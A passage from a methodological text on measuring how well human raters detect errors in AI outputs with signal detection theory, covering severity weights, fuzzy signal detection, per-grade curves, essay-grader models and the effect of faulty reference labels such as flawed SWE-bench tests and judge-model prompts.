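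Radiologists had a different reason for introducing weights. The ordinary AFROC curve counts lesions, so a scan with six lesions affects the result six times as much as a scan with one. Chakraborty and Zhai (2016), in *On the meaning of the weighted alternative free‐response operating characteristic figure*, analyse a version that gives each lesion a weight for its clinical importance and makes the weights within each scan add up to 1. Every diseased scan then counts equally. The area under the weighted curve is

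θ = (1 / K₁K₂) × Σ W × ψ

where K₁ is the number of normal scans and K₂ the number of diseased ones. The sum runs over every pairing of a lesion with a normal scan, and W is the lesion's weight. ψ is 1 if the lesion has a higher rating than the highest-rated mark on the normal scan, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise.

This example reuses the four sound answers from the earlier AFROC example, whose highest-rated marks were none, none, none and 2, and adds an invented flawed answer. The flawed answer contains a major error, the claim that ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin, and a minor one, the wrong launch year. Their weights of 5 and 1 become 5/6 and 1/6 so that they add up to 1. The rater marks the major error with a rating of 2 and misses the minor one.

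| Error | W | Rating | Wins and ties against four sound answers | Score | W × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied interaction | 5/6 | 2 | 3 wins, 1 tie | 3.5 | 2.92 |
| Wrong year | 1/6 | None | 3 ties | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The total is 3.17 out of 4, or 0.79. If the rater had instead marked the year and missed the interaction, the total would be 1.83, or 0.46. With equal weights, both cases would score 0.625.

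Giving each output equal weight can affect the result more than the severity weights do. The earlier example had five errors, rated 3, 2, 1, none and none, and an unweighted area of 0.675. Suppose a long answer contains four of them (3, 2, 1 and none) and a short answer contains the other unmarked one. If the errors within each answer have equal weights, the long answer scores 0.75 and the short one 0.375, so the weighted area is 0.56. The short answer's only error, which the rater overlooked, now counts for half of the result instead of a fifth.

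Weighting can also raise the area. *Meanings of FROC figures of merit*, another chapter of Chakraborty's online book, gives an example with eight invented scans in which weighting raises the area from 0.771 to 0.788. Chakraborty and Zhai tried both versions on three sets of clinical readings and got comparable results.

When applied to text, the method shows only which errors matter more within an output, because the weights in each output add up to 1. A wrong year gets a weight of 1 if it is the answer's only error, while the denied interaction in the example gets 5/6. The researcher could add a second weight for each output. Zhou and colleagues do something similar by rating each question's risk from 1 to 5 and weighting the scores by risk when averaging them, although this gives up the equal weighting of outputs that radiologists wanted.

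### Severity as a cost

There is a case for keeping severity out of d′ altogether. Signal detection theory already has a place for consequences, namely the choice of cut-off. For any impression an output leaves, one can ask how many times likelier that impression is if the output is incorrect than if it is correct. This number is the likelihood ratio. A rater who wants the best results on average should reject whenever it exceeds

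β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

where p is the share of outputs that are incorrect. With two normal curves of equal width, the matching value of c is ln(β)/d′.

For the 80 sound answers and the 60 with a major error, p is 60/140. If both mistakes count equally and correct verdicts score zero, β is 1.33 and the best c is 0.16, as before. If missing a major error counts five times as much as a false alarm, β drops to 0.27 and the best c to −0.73. The rater should then reject 95% of the answers with a major error, but also 43% of the sound ones. d′ stays at 1.81.

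Including severity weights in d′ blurs this separation. In the table of weights, the same 200 verdicts gave a d′ from 1.28 to 1.76, depending on how harmful the researcher believed major errors to be. A hospital and a quiz website could therefore report different sensitivities for the same raters and answers. The weighted d′ also changes with the rater's cut-off. Based on the curves, it would be about 1.52 instead of 1.62 if the rater moved to the cut-off that rejects 43% of sound answers. A researcher who reports the weighted d′ and then uses the same weights to choose the best cut-off counts severity twice.

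A weighted hit rate also leaves out the penalty for false alarms, which strongly affects the conclusion. If a missed major error carries a penalty of 5 points, and a missed minor error or a false alarm carries 1, the rater's verdicts on the 200 answers total 8 + 42 + 90 = 140 points. The best single cut-off would reduce this to about 63, but it would reject 58% of the sound answers. If the penalty for a false alarm were 3 points, the best cut-off would reject 28% of the sound answers. Weights of 1 and 5 for missed errors are therefore not enough to choose a cut-off without a penalty for false alarms.

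Someone deciding whether human review is enough protection for a medical chatbot wants to know how much of the potential harm the reviewers would stop. A weighted rate measures this, and d′ does not. In the invented set, the rater stopped 228 of 360 severity points, or 63%. This percentage is meaningful if the weights are defensible, and it requires no assumptions about normal curves. Converting it to a z-score is harder to defend, because the weighted group of flawed answers is a mixture of two curves. The researcher can report the 63% beside F and leave d′ unweighted.

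The cost argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that raters place outputs on a single scale and choose one cut-off. A rater who finds an error usually also sees how serious it is, and can approve an answer with a wrong year while rejecting another on a mere suspicion about a drug interaction. The rater in the invented set tolerated known minor errors. Separate rates for each grade can describe such a policy, as can methods that let an output be partly incorrect, but no single value of c can, whatever the costs.

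### Whether people agree on severity

All of these calculations assume that the grades are right. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, pairs of professional annotators marked errors in the same translations from WMT's 2023 competition. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.51 when any overlap between two marks counted as a match. When both also had to give the error the same severity, agreement was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. On the 2025 data, which used the simpler ESA procedure, the figures for major and minor errors were 0.32 and 0.23.

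People seem to agree more about serious errors than about slight ones. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), human annotators found 46.8% of the errors that experts had marked, but 65.3% of the severe ones. This favours weighting by severity, because the heavier weights then go to the more reliable labels. Agreement was highest where a rule determined the score. For translations into Egyptian Arabic in the 2025 data, it was above 0.90 on a scale where 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. About 60% of those translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic, and the instructions were to score these as zero.

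Better annotators can find more minor errors without finding many more major ones. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators and a larger group of in-house evaluators judge the same translations from English into Russian. The translators found 1.74 major errors per passage and the evaluators 1.68, but the translators found 2.59 minor errors and the evaluators only 1.66. Despite the similar totals for major errors, the groups' annotations differed, and the evaluators marked only 52% of all the errors that the translators marked. Popov and colleagues think two grades of severity are too few, and use a scale from 1 to 5.

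Lommel and colleagues argue that such disagreement comes from language itself, and that trained linguists agree much more about a long sample than about a single sentence. This is plausible for averages over many pages, but it helps less when a researcher needs a grade for each error. In the Galen study, at least two experts graded every passage and then settled their differences in discussion. This produces one set of grades but doesn't show how closely other experts would have agreed with it.

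Weights reduce the effect of such disagreements on bias. Suppose a second expert regrades 12 of the 60 answers with minor errors as having major errors, and the rater had rejected six of those 12. Under the tolerant threshold, c rises from 0.18 to 0.29. With weights of 1 and 5, it rises only from 0.47 to 0.49, because answers with minor errors already counted as incorrect, as did those with major errors. In this example, d′ hardly changes under either rule.

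### Weighted scores and overall judgments

A second test of the weights is whether the weighted totals match people's ratings of whole outputs. Freitag and colleagues had one group of professional translators mark errors and another rate the same translations from 0 to 6. For English into German, the totals and the ratings ranked ten sets of translations in the same order, except that the sixth and seventh were swapped. For Chinese into English, the only difference was a tie. Crowd workers using the same 0-to-6 scale ranked the translations quite differently, and for Chinese into English they put one of the two human translations seventh of ten. The weighted totals matched expert opinion very well, though only for averages over more than a thousand passages.

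Agreement is weaker on single outputs. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites figures from the same study for how well two annotators' weighted scores agreed on a passage, 0.584 for German and 0.412 for Chinese. Those were better than the figures for overall ratings, so listing errors makes people more consistent, though they still disagree a lot.

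Popov and colleagues found a clearer mismatch within a single set of annotations. On the translators' overall scores, the human translation came first with 83.94, practically level with the best machine system at 83.87. On weighted penalties of 5 and 1 it came third, significantly behind that system. The translators had given errors of meaning an average severity of 3.89 and errors of form, such as clumsy phrasing, 2.74. The machine was more accurate but less fluent than the human translation, so weights based on severity favoured the machine. When Popov and colleagues instead added up the grades from 1 to 5 directly, the human translation came second, and the differences among the top three were no longer significant.

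A study that compares people's approval with penalty totals has the same problem if fluency affects the raters' approval but not the penalties. A high correlation between weighted scores and human scores isn't always good evidence for the weights either. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) scores answers by whether they meet a question's mandatory, important and optional requirements, with a weight for each class. These scores came much closer to human scores than a language model's direct ratings did, with a mean squared error of 0.50 against 4.72 on a ten-point scale. But the human graders were told to calculate the same weighted score, so the comparison tests the software's arithmetic and judgment, not the weights. A test of the weights needs overall ratings from people who have never seen them, as in the study by Freitag and colleagues.

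## Graded truth: fuzzy signal detection and separate rates for each grade

Severity weights change how much a verdict counts, but an answer whose only error is a wrong launch year must still be labeled either correct or incorrect. Fuzzy signal detection lets it count as partly correct and partly incorrect. A simpler alternative is to sort answers into three groups (sound, minor errors and major errors) and measure how far apart the rater places the groups.

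### Degrees of incorrectness

Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, lets a thing belong to a category to some degree. A room at 70°F might be fully comfortable and one at 60°F half comfortable. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, applied this to signals, including conflicts between aircraft. US air traffic rules count two aircraft at low altitude as in conflict if they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller who reacts to a pair 6 miles apart has raised a false alarm by the rule, though few people would call it a mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues instead give each distance a degree of conflict, which is 1 for a collision, 0.90 at 5 miles, 0.87 at 6, 0.50 at 10 and 0 at about 20.

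For outputs, s is the degree to which an output is incorrect, and r is how strongly the rater rejects it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The method divides each judgment among the four outcomes. The overlap, min(s, r), is a hit. If r is below s, the shortfall, max(s − r, 0), is a miss. If r is above s, the excess, max(r − s, 0), is a false alarm. The rest, min(1 − s, 1 − r), is a correct rejection, the standard term for rightly reporting no signal, which here means correctly approving the output. The four shares add up to 1. The table shows them for an output with s = 0.3, such as an answer with only a minor error, and for one that is wholly incorrect.

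| s | r | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A rater makes no error if r equals s. Parasuraman and colleagues chose these formulas because they reduce to the ordinary table of outcomes when s and r are both 0 or 1, and because the other formulas they tried gave implausible results. They don't claim their formulas are the best possible.

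To get the rates, the researcher adds up the shares over all outputs:

H = Σ min(s, r) / Σ s

F = Σ max(r − s, 0) / Σ (1 − s)

The usual formulas then turn H and F into d′ and c.

### The 200 answers scored by degree

In the invented set of 200 answers, let s be 0 for the 80 sound answers, 0.3 for the 60 with only minor errors and 1 for the 60 with a major error. The rater could only approve (r = 0) or reject (r = 1). Each of the 18 rejected answers with minor errors therefore counts as 0.3 of a hit and 0.7 of a false alarm:

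H = (42 + 0.3 × 18) / (60 + 0.3 × 60) = 47.4/78 = 0.61

F = (8 + 0.7 × 18) / (80 + 0.7 × 60) = 20.6/122 = 0.17

This gives a d′ of 1.23 and a c of 0.34. The hit rate equals the severity-weighted hit rate with weights of 0.3 and 1, but here the other 0.7 of each answer with a minor error also counts towards the false-alarm rate. The next table shows how the results change with the value of s for minor errors.

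| s for minor errors | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tolerant threshold) | 0.70 | 0.19 | 1.42 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 1.23 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 1 (strict threshold) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

The criterion c rises steadily from its tolerant value to its strict one, but d′ dips below both its tolerant and strict values. It dips because any yes-or-no verdict on a partly wrong answer counts partly as an error. With s = 0.3, approving the answer is 0.3 of a miss and rejecting it is 0.7 of a false alarm. A rater who rejects all 60 answers with a major error and approves the other 140 has an H of only 0.77 and an F of 0. If the rater also rejects every answer with a minor error, H rises to 1 but F rises to 0.34.

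Parasuraman and colleagues recognize this penalty and warn against comparing raters who can only say yes or no with raters who can give any r. They prefer to remedy it by collecting a graded response, even if the final action is yes or no. In the invented set, the rater noticed an error in each of 22 answers but still approved them. Twenty of these had minor errors and two had a major error. If the form had offered "minor error only", scored as r = 0.3, and the rater had chosen it for all 22, H would have risen from 0.61 to 0.69 while F stayed at 0.17, giving a d′ of 1.46. The rater would have received credit for noticing minor errors without having to reject the answers.

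### Do fuzzy rates fit the two-curve picture?

The formulas for d′ and c assume two normal curves of equal width, but fuzzy rates are sums of partial outcomes and might not meet that assumption. Szalma and Hancock (2013) tested whether they do in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*. Six students judged how long a grey square stayed on a screen. It appeared for one of seven durations, from 200 to 320 milliseconds in the harder version and from 200 to 680 in the easier one. The value of s rose from 0 for the shortest duration to 1 for the longest, in steps of one sixth. The students answered on a seven-key scale, which gave r in the same steps.

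Szalma and Hancock moved the students' cut-offs by changing the points at stake. In one condition the penalty for an underestimate was ten times the penalty for an overestimate, in another the penalties were reversed, and in a third they were equal. Each student therefore produced three pairs of H and F at each level of difficulty. If both curves are normal, a plot of z(H) against z(F) is a straight line, and if they are also equally wide, its slope is 1. A second experiment repeated both versions with four new people and added a version with 24 durations and another with only yes-or-no answers.

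In the tests with graded answers, the fuzzy rates were consistent with normal curves in 22 of 24 cases and with normal curves of equal width in 16. Equal width fit best in the harder versions. Szalma and Hancock conclude that the standard formulas are reasonable for fuzzy rates, but found the evidence for equal width less consistent. Three pairs of rates can reveal only a large departure from a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence. The durations also had an exact physical measure, unlike errors in an answer.

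The yes-or-no version of the experiment is closest to a study of approval. One of the four people misread the instructions, and another's data fitted neither model. For the other two, the fuzzy d′ was 1.16 and 0.82, while the ordinary analysis of the same answers, with the middle duration counted as noise, gave 1.69 and 1.07. Yes-or-no verdicts again lowered the fuzzy d′ relative to the ordinary analysis, this time in real data.

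With graded answers, the fuzzy d′ was higher than the ordinary one. In the harder version of the first experiment, the fuzzy d′ averaged 1.19, while the ordinary d′ ranged from 0.33 to 0.78 for the four students whose data fitted the model when the middle duration counted as noise. Szalma and Hancock attribute the difference to the information the ordinary analysis loses when it reduces seven grades to two.

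That can't be the whole explanation, because the fuzzy formulas give credit for answers that contain no information. With seven equally common durations, a student who pressed the middle key every time without looking at the screen would have H = 2.5/3.5 = 0.71 and F = 1/3.5 = 0.29, so d′ would be 1.13. This is almost as high as the average for students who were trying. Pressing keys at random gives a d′ of about 0.61 on average. The middle key does well because it is never wrong by more than half the scale. The ordinary analysis shows that the actual students could tell the durations apart to some extent, but the increase in d′ is not evidence that the fuzzy method measures their ability better.

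A d′ of 0 therefore marks a rater who can't tell good from bad only when the verdicts are yes or no. If a rater rejects outputs at random with probability p, H and F both average p, and d′ is 0. But in the invented set, someone who ticks "minor error only" for all 200 answers without reading them has an H of 0.46 and an F of 0.20. Researchers who use graded responses should calculate such a rater's score and report it beside the real raters' scores.

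The formulas can also be too harsh on a rater who avoids the ends of the scale. Parasuraman and colleagues give an example with 11 signals, from s = 0 to s = 1, in which the responses run only from 0.3 to 0.7. The responses put the signals in the right order and correlate almost perfectly with s, yet the fuzzy formulas give a d′ of about 1.85. A rater who used the whole scale accurately would make no errors. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest also measuring the correlation between s and the response r, which does not penalize this kind of caution. A rater who always gives the same response gets no credit on this measure, because a constant response does not correlate with s.

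### Where the degrees come from

The choice of s is the most contestable step. Parasuraman and colleagues accept that it can be subjective, but reply that ordinary cut-offs are often arbitrary too. They also point out that the degree can usually be based on something measurable, such as the distance between two aircraft. A wrong launch year has no such measure, and the obvious substitutes measure different things.

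One option is to set s to the share of an output's claims that are false. In the invented set, each answer has 10 claims, so s would be 0.1 for minor errors and 0.3 for major ones. H is then 0.60, F is 0.30 and d′ is 0.76. This is the same misleading result as spreading each verdict over all the claims in an answer, because both methods count an answer with three false claims as 0.7 correct, even if one of those claims could put someone in hospital.

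Another substitute is the share of experts who would call the output incorrect, so s is 0.3 if three experts in ten would reject an answer. But this measures disagreement among experts rather than how wrong the output is. All ten might agree that the launch year is wrong and that it hardly matters. A third option is to ask a panel to rate how wrong each output is and take the average. This comes closest to what s should mean, although the panel's scale has no natural midpoint.

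r has to be measured on the same scale as s. Researchers often ask raters how confident they are, as Wen and colleagues did, but a rater can be completely certain that an answer contains a trivial mistake. If s = 0.3 for that answer, the rater's r on a confidence scale would be 1, which counts as 0.7 of a false alarm. On a scale of how wrong the answer is, r would be 0.3 and the judgment would be perfect. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly argue that, for aircraft, it is better to measure both s and r by distance than to base one on distance and the other on probability.

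Even an agreed scale doesn't make models comparable. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that the "luck of the draw" can favour one operator over another, because an operator who receives more signals with middling values of s will find it harder to score well. Raters have the same problem when they judge models with different kinds of error. In the earlier comparison, raters rejected each kind of answer equally often for an older and a newer model, but the newer one made more minor errors and fewer major ones. With s = 0.3 for minor errors, d′ is 1.50 for the older model and 0.91 for the newer. This false difference of 0.58 is larger than the one under the strict threshold (0.51) or the tolerant threshold (0.19).

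When graded responses are impractical, Parasuraman and colleagues suggest rounding s to 0 or 1, leaving out the middling cases, or repeating the ordinary analysis with several cut-offs. All three bring back a response-level threshold.

### A curve for each grade

The researcher can instead keep the grades separate and give each its own curve. With sound answers centred at 0 and a single cut-off at 1.28, the invented rater's rejection rates of 10%, 30% and 70% put answers with minor errors at 0.76 and those with a major error at 1.81, as before. These distances are the d′ values for the two grades, and they differ by 1.05. Calculating c separately for each grade would give two figures, 0.90 and 0.38, for the same cut-off, so it is clearer to report the cut-off's position, 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the sound answers.

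Separate rates require a judgment about which answers have a minor error, but no number for how wrong that error is. The mixture of grades doesn't affect d′ either. The older and newer models both get 0.76 for minor errors and 1.81 for major ones, because the raters treated each kind of answer the same way for both models. Each d′ is less precise, however, because it rests on fewer answers. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.3 for minor errors and from 1.3 to 2.3 for major ones. Both estimates also use the same 80 sound answers, so if the false-alarm rate happens to be too low in the sample, both will be too high.

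Szalma and Hancock considered using one curve per grade but rejected it for fuzzy analysis, because their formulas produce a single criterion and a continuous s would need infinitely many curves. They prefer to keep two curves and imagine that each stimulus draws on both in proportion to s, although they admit that nobody has yet found a way to sample from two curves like this. The objection has little force for a researcher with three grades, because three curves are easy to estimate and an answer with a wrong launch year belongs wholly to the minor-error grade.

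The distances show what makes this rater reject, which depends on the rater's policy as well as on which errors the rater notices. If every error the rater noticed counts as a detection, whatever the verdict, the detection rate rises from 30% to 63% for minor errors and from 70% to 73% for major ones. With the false-alarm rate still at 10%, the distances become 1.62 and 1.90. Minor errors were nearly as noticeable to this rater as major ones, and most of the original gap of 1.05 came from the rater's willingness to let minor errors pass.

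### The assumption of equal spread

The positions 0.76 and 1.81 also assume that all three curves are equally wide. If the curve for major errors were 1.5 times as wide as the curve for sound answers, its rejection rate of 70% would put its centre at 2.07 instead of 1.81. The same change to the curve for minor errors would move its centre from 0.76 to 0.50. The centres move in opposite directions because widening a curve at a fixed rejection rate moves its centre away from the cut-off, and the two centres are on opposite sides of it.

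Yes-or-no verdicts can't show which picture is right, because they give only three rejection rates and the researcher uses all three to find two centres and one cut-off. A five-point scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right" has four cut-offs, which gives 12 rates across three grades. There are eight unknowns (two centres, two widths and four cut-offs), so four rates are left over to test the fit. The researcher can also plot the z-values for one grade against those for sound answers, as Szalma and Hancock did with H and F, and read the relative width from the slope. In the two versions they ran in both experiments, the signal curve was the wider one whenever the fuzzy data fitted a model with unequal widths.

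Comparing two models' rates for each grade also requires that errors of the same grade be equally hard to spot in both models' answers. Using more grades makes this more likely but leaves fewer answers in each grade.

### Models of essay graders

Educational testing has a developed version of this approach, because essays rarely divide into right and wrong. DeCarlo, in *On Some Applications of Signal Detection Theory in Psychology and Education*, describes an extension of signal detection theory for grading essays in large-scale tests. Each essay belongs to one of several true categories, which correspond to the levels of the scoring guide. The grader sees the category only through a noisy impression and turns that impression into a score by comparing it with a row of cut-offs. In a common form of the model, the chance of a score of k or lower is

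P(score ≤ k) = Φ(cₖ − d × η)

where η is the true category, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, cₖ is the grader's cut-off between scores k and k + 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the reverse of z. A severe grader's cut-offs are all higher than usual, which makes low scores more likely. A grader who avoids extreme scores has outer cut-offs that are far apart, and one who grades carelessly has a small d.

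This form has one d for each grader, so it assumes that the categories are evenly spaced. For the invented rater, the closest evenly spaced model has gaps of 0.90 and predicts rejection rates of 9%, 33% and 68%, and 200 answers are too few to distinguish these from 10%, 30% and 70%. The evenly spaced model would fit the errors that the rater noticed much worse, since the gaps there are 1.62 and 0.28. DeCarlo and Zhou (2020), in *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring*, relax the assumption so that a grader can distinguish some neighbouring categories better than others. The extended model is the safer starting point for rating outputs, because there is no reason to expect the steps from sound to minor and from minor to major to be equal.

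Unlike the calculation above, these models don't need to be given the true categories. They estimate them, along with each grader's d and cut-offs, from the scores that several graders give to the same essays. That takes a lot of data. For the doctoral thesis *Studies of Extensions of HRM-SDT for Constructed Responses*, Zhou generated 100 data sets from the evenly spaced model and then tried to recover the values behind them. Recovery was excellent when every grader scored every essay, and reasonable when each scored only a share under a balanced plan. Because the simulations fitted the same model that had produced the data, they show how much scoring the method needs but not whether real graders behave as it assumes.

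*Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring* (DeCarlo, 2010) adds a further level and applies the extended model to several tests run by ETS, an American testing organization. Graders' scores depend on each essay's true category, which in turn depends on the writer's ability. With language models in place of the test-takers, this approach would separate how often a model makes minor or major errors from how well raters notice them, which are mixed together when answers are scored with a strict or tolerant threshold.

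Inferring the categories from raters' judgments is risky when testing whether raters approve the right things. If most raters believe an invented statistic, the model will put the answer in a good category and treat the one rater who objected as unreliable. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the categories with reference labels and using the model only to estimate each rater's distances and cut-offs.

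## Errors in the reference labels

Fixed categories help only if the reference labels are right. Labellers misread sources, tests reject working programs, and automated graders sometimes apply a rule the researcher didn't intend. Each kind of mistake changes the estimates of d′ and c, and some make raters look better than they are.

### How wrong labels change H and F

Suppose a share e of the outputs labelled incorrect are in fact correct. The rater rejects these at the rate F, like any other correct outputs, and rejects the rest of the group at the rate H. The researcher therefore observes a mixture:

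observed H = (1 − e)H + eF

Let g be the share of outputs labelled correct that are in fact incorrect. The rater rejects these at the rate H and the rest of the group at the rate F, so

observed F = (1 − g)F + gH

Suppose the rater approves 70% of correct items (H = 0.70) and 10% of incorrect ones (F = 0.10). If 20% of the items labeled correct are actually incorrect (e) and 10% of those labeled incorrect are actually correct (g), the observed H is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.58, and the observed F is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.16. The rater's measured sensitivity, d′, falls from 1.81 to 1.20, while the criterion, c, rises only from 0.38 to 0.40.

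Subtracting one formula from the other shows why d′ falls:

observed H − observed F = (1 − e − g)(H − F)

Here the gap between the rates shrinks from 0.60 to 0.42. c barely changes because z(H) falls by about 0.3 and z(F) rises by about the same amount. When the mistakes are all on one side, c shifts. With e at 20% and no mistakes among the outputs labelled correct, d′ is 1.48 and c rises to 0.54, so the rater looks more lenient. With g at 10% and e at zero, d′ is 1.52 and c falls to 0.24, so the rater looks stricter. c can also shift when the shares are equal. If both are 15%, c falls to 0.30, because H is closer to 1 than F is to 0, and z changes faster near 0 and 1.

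Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between raters. Suppose a second rater has an H of 0.90 and the same F of 0.10. The two raters' d′ values differ by 0.76 with perfect labels, but by only 0.36 when e is 20% and g is 10%.

### Good labellers and rare errors

The size of e depends on how common incorrect outputs are as well as on how careful the labellers are. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* works through an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, in which the reference labels are right for 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. The labels mark 90 of the 100 positives and 90 of the 900 negatives as positive, so half of the positive labels are wrong. A classifier that catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 20% of negatives appears to catch 50% of positives and wrongly flag about 21% of negatives. In signal detection terms,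 its apparent d′ is 0.82 instead of 1.68, and its apparent c is 0.41 instead of 0, although the classifier has no bias.

*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives the general formula. In any realistic case, the error in the hit rate disappears only if the reference never labels a sound item as faulty. This condition matters more as models improve. Shen counted errors in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers. If a labeller caught all of those but also wrongly marked 5% of the sound answers as faulty, 52% of the answers labelled "incorrect" would be sound.

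### When raters and labellers make the same mistakes

The formulas assume that raters treat a mislabelled output like any other output that is truly correct or truly incorrect. But raters often misjudge the same outputs that a labeller misjudged. In the next table, a researcher has labelled 100 outputs incorrect, of which 20 are correct, and 100 outputs correct, of which 10 are incorrect. The invented raters in the two rows are equally good. Each rejects 63 of the 90 truly incorrect outputs and 11 of the 110 truly correct ones, so the real d′ is 1.81 and the real c is 0.38 in both rows.

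| Rater's mistakes | Rejected, of 100 labelled incorrect | Rejected, of 100 labelled correct | Observed d′ | Observed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the labeller's | 56 of the 80 incorrect, 2 of the 20 correct | 7 of the 10 incorrect, 9 of the 90 correct | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Often the same as the labeller's | 62 of the 80 incorrect, 9 of the 20 correct | 1 of the 10 incorrect, 2 of the 90 correct | 2.43 | 0.66 |

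The second rater appears twice as sensitive as the first because many of the shared mistakes count as successes under the labels. The same problem occurs in medical testing. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example that compares a test with a reference that detects only half of the patients with the disease. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the test's measured hit rate equals its true hit rate of 80%. If their results are correlated at 0.4 among those patients, the measured rate rises to 96%.

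Comparisons between groups of raters can still be reliable despite some label error, but not when only one group shares the labellers' mistakes. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the difference between two tests' hit rates was strongly biased only in that situation. This could happen when specialists write the labels for a study comparing specialist and lay raters. If the specialists all learned the same outdated fact about a drug, lay raters who know better will look worse.

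### Tests that reject correct programs

Test-based labels can often be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct program need not share. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

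The first fault occurs, for example, in the tests for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description doesn't mention, so a valid solution that uses another name fails before the tests examine its behaviour. The second occurs in a problem from sympy, a mathematics library. The developers' original change fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the description gives only one.

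A rater who approves a working patch of this kind is right, but the approval is scored as a miss because the label is wrong. METR found such a wrongful rejection for only one of the 27 problems it checked. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model often failed, where flawed tests are likely to be concentrated. Even if all the other problems were sound, 82 flawed problems would be 16% of the benchmark.

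The same concentration raises e. A model with the highest score OpenAI cites, 80.9%, fails about 95 problems. Flawed tests could account for a large part of that model's "incorrect" labels, although it passes some of the 82 flawed problems and some patches that fail a flawed test are also wrong. A patch that passes a flawed test is not necessarily better than one that fails it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to a parameter that it appeared to remember from the project's release notes.

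OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these (27.4% of all public tasks), while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

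The faults in SWE-Bench Pro create both kinds of label error. Overly strict tests label correct programs as incorrect, which raises e. Tests with low coverage let incomplete fixes pass, which raises g. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. This disagreement matters for c, because a researcher who trusted the agents would expect the labels to make raters look more lenient than a researcher who trusted the engineers would. These percentages are shares of tasks, but a researcher needs shares of programs, because one broken task can mislabel anywhere from none to all of the programs written for it.

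### Automated labels and human labels

Researchers often have a language model label answers to questions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared such labels with human ones on 900 answers that three small models gave to 300 questions. The human labeller called an answer incorrect if any specific claim in it was false. Judge models labelled the same answers using different prompts. One prompt told them to count a claim as an error if the short reference answer did not support it, and another told them to do so only if the claim contradicted the reference or was false.

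The wording of the prompt greatly affected the labels. One question asked which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer was "Melbourne". Under the support prompt, GPT-5-mini labelled an answer incorrect for adding the correct fact that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The following table gives e and g, calculated from the study's counts with the human labels taken as the truth. The last two columns apply the formulas to the invented rater, whose real d′ is 1.81 and real c is 0.38.

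| Source of labels | e | g | Observed d′ | Observed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 49% | 3% | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4, falsehood prompt | 18% | 10% | 1.23 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 19% | 9% | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| Word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L) | 23% | 31% | 0.72 | 0.21 |

With the support prompt, nearly half of the answers that GPT-5.4 labelled incorrect were correct, which would make the invented rater appear to have lost half of their sensitivity and become far more lenient. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled answers much as GPT-5.4 did under each prompt, so using a stronger model doesn't remove the need to define what counts as an error. Even the better labels have an e of about 20% and a g of about 10%, the values used in the first worked example.

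*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for dental disease, distinguishes the accuracy of a reference from its construct validity, which is whether the label describes what the study claims to measure. GPT-5.4's labels under the support prompt might accurately describe what a short reference answer supports, but they fail as labels of whether an answer is true.

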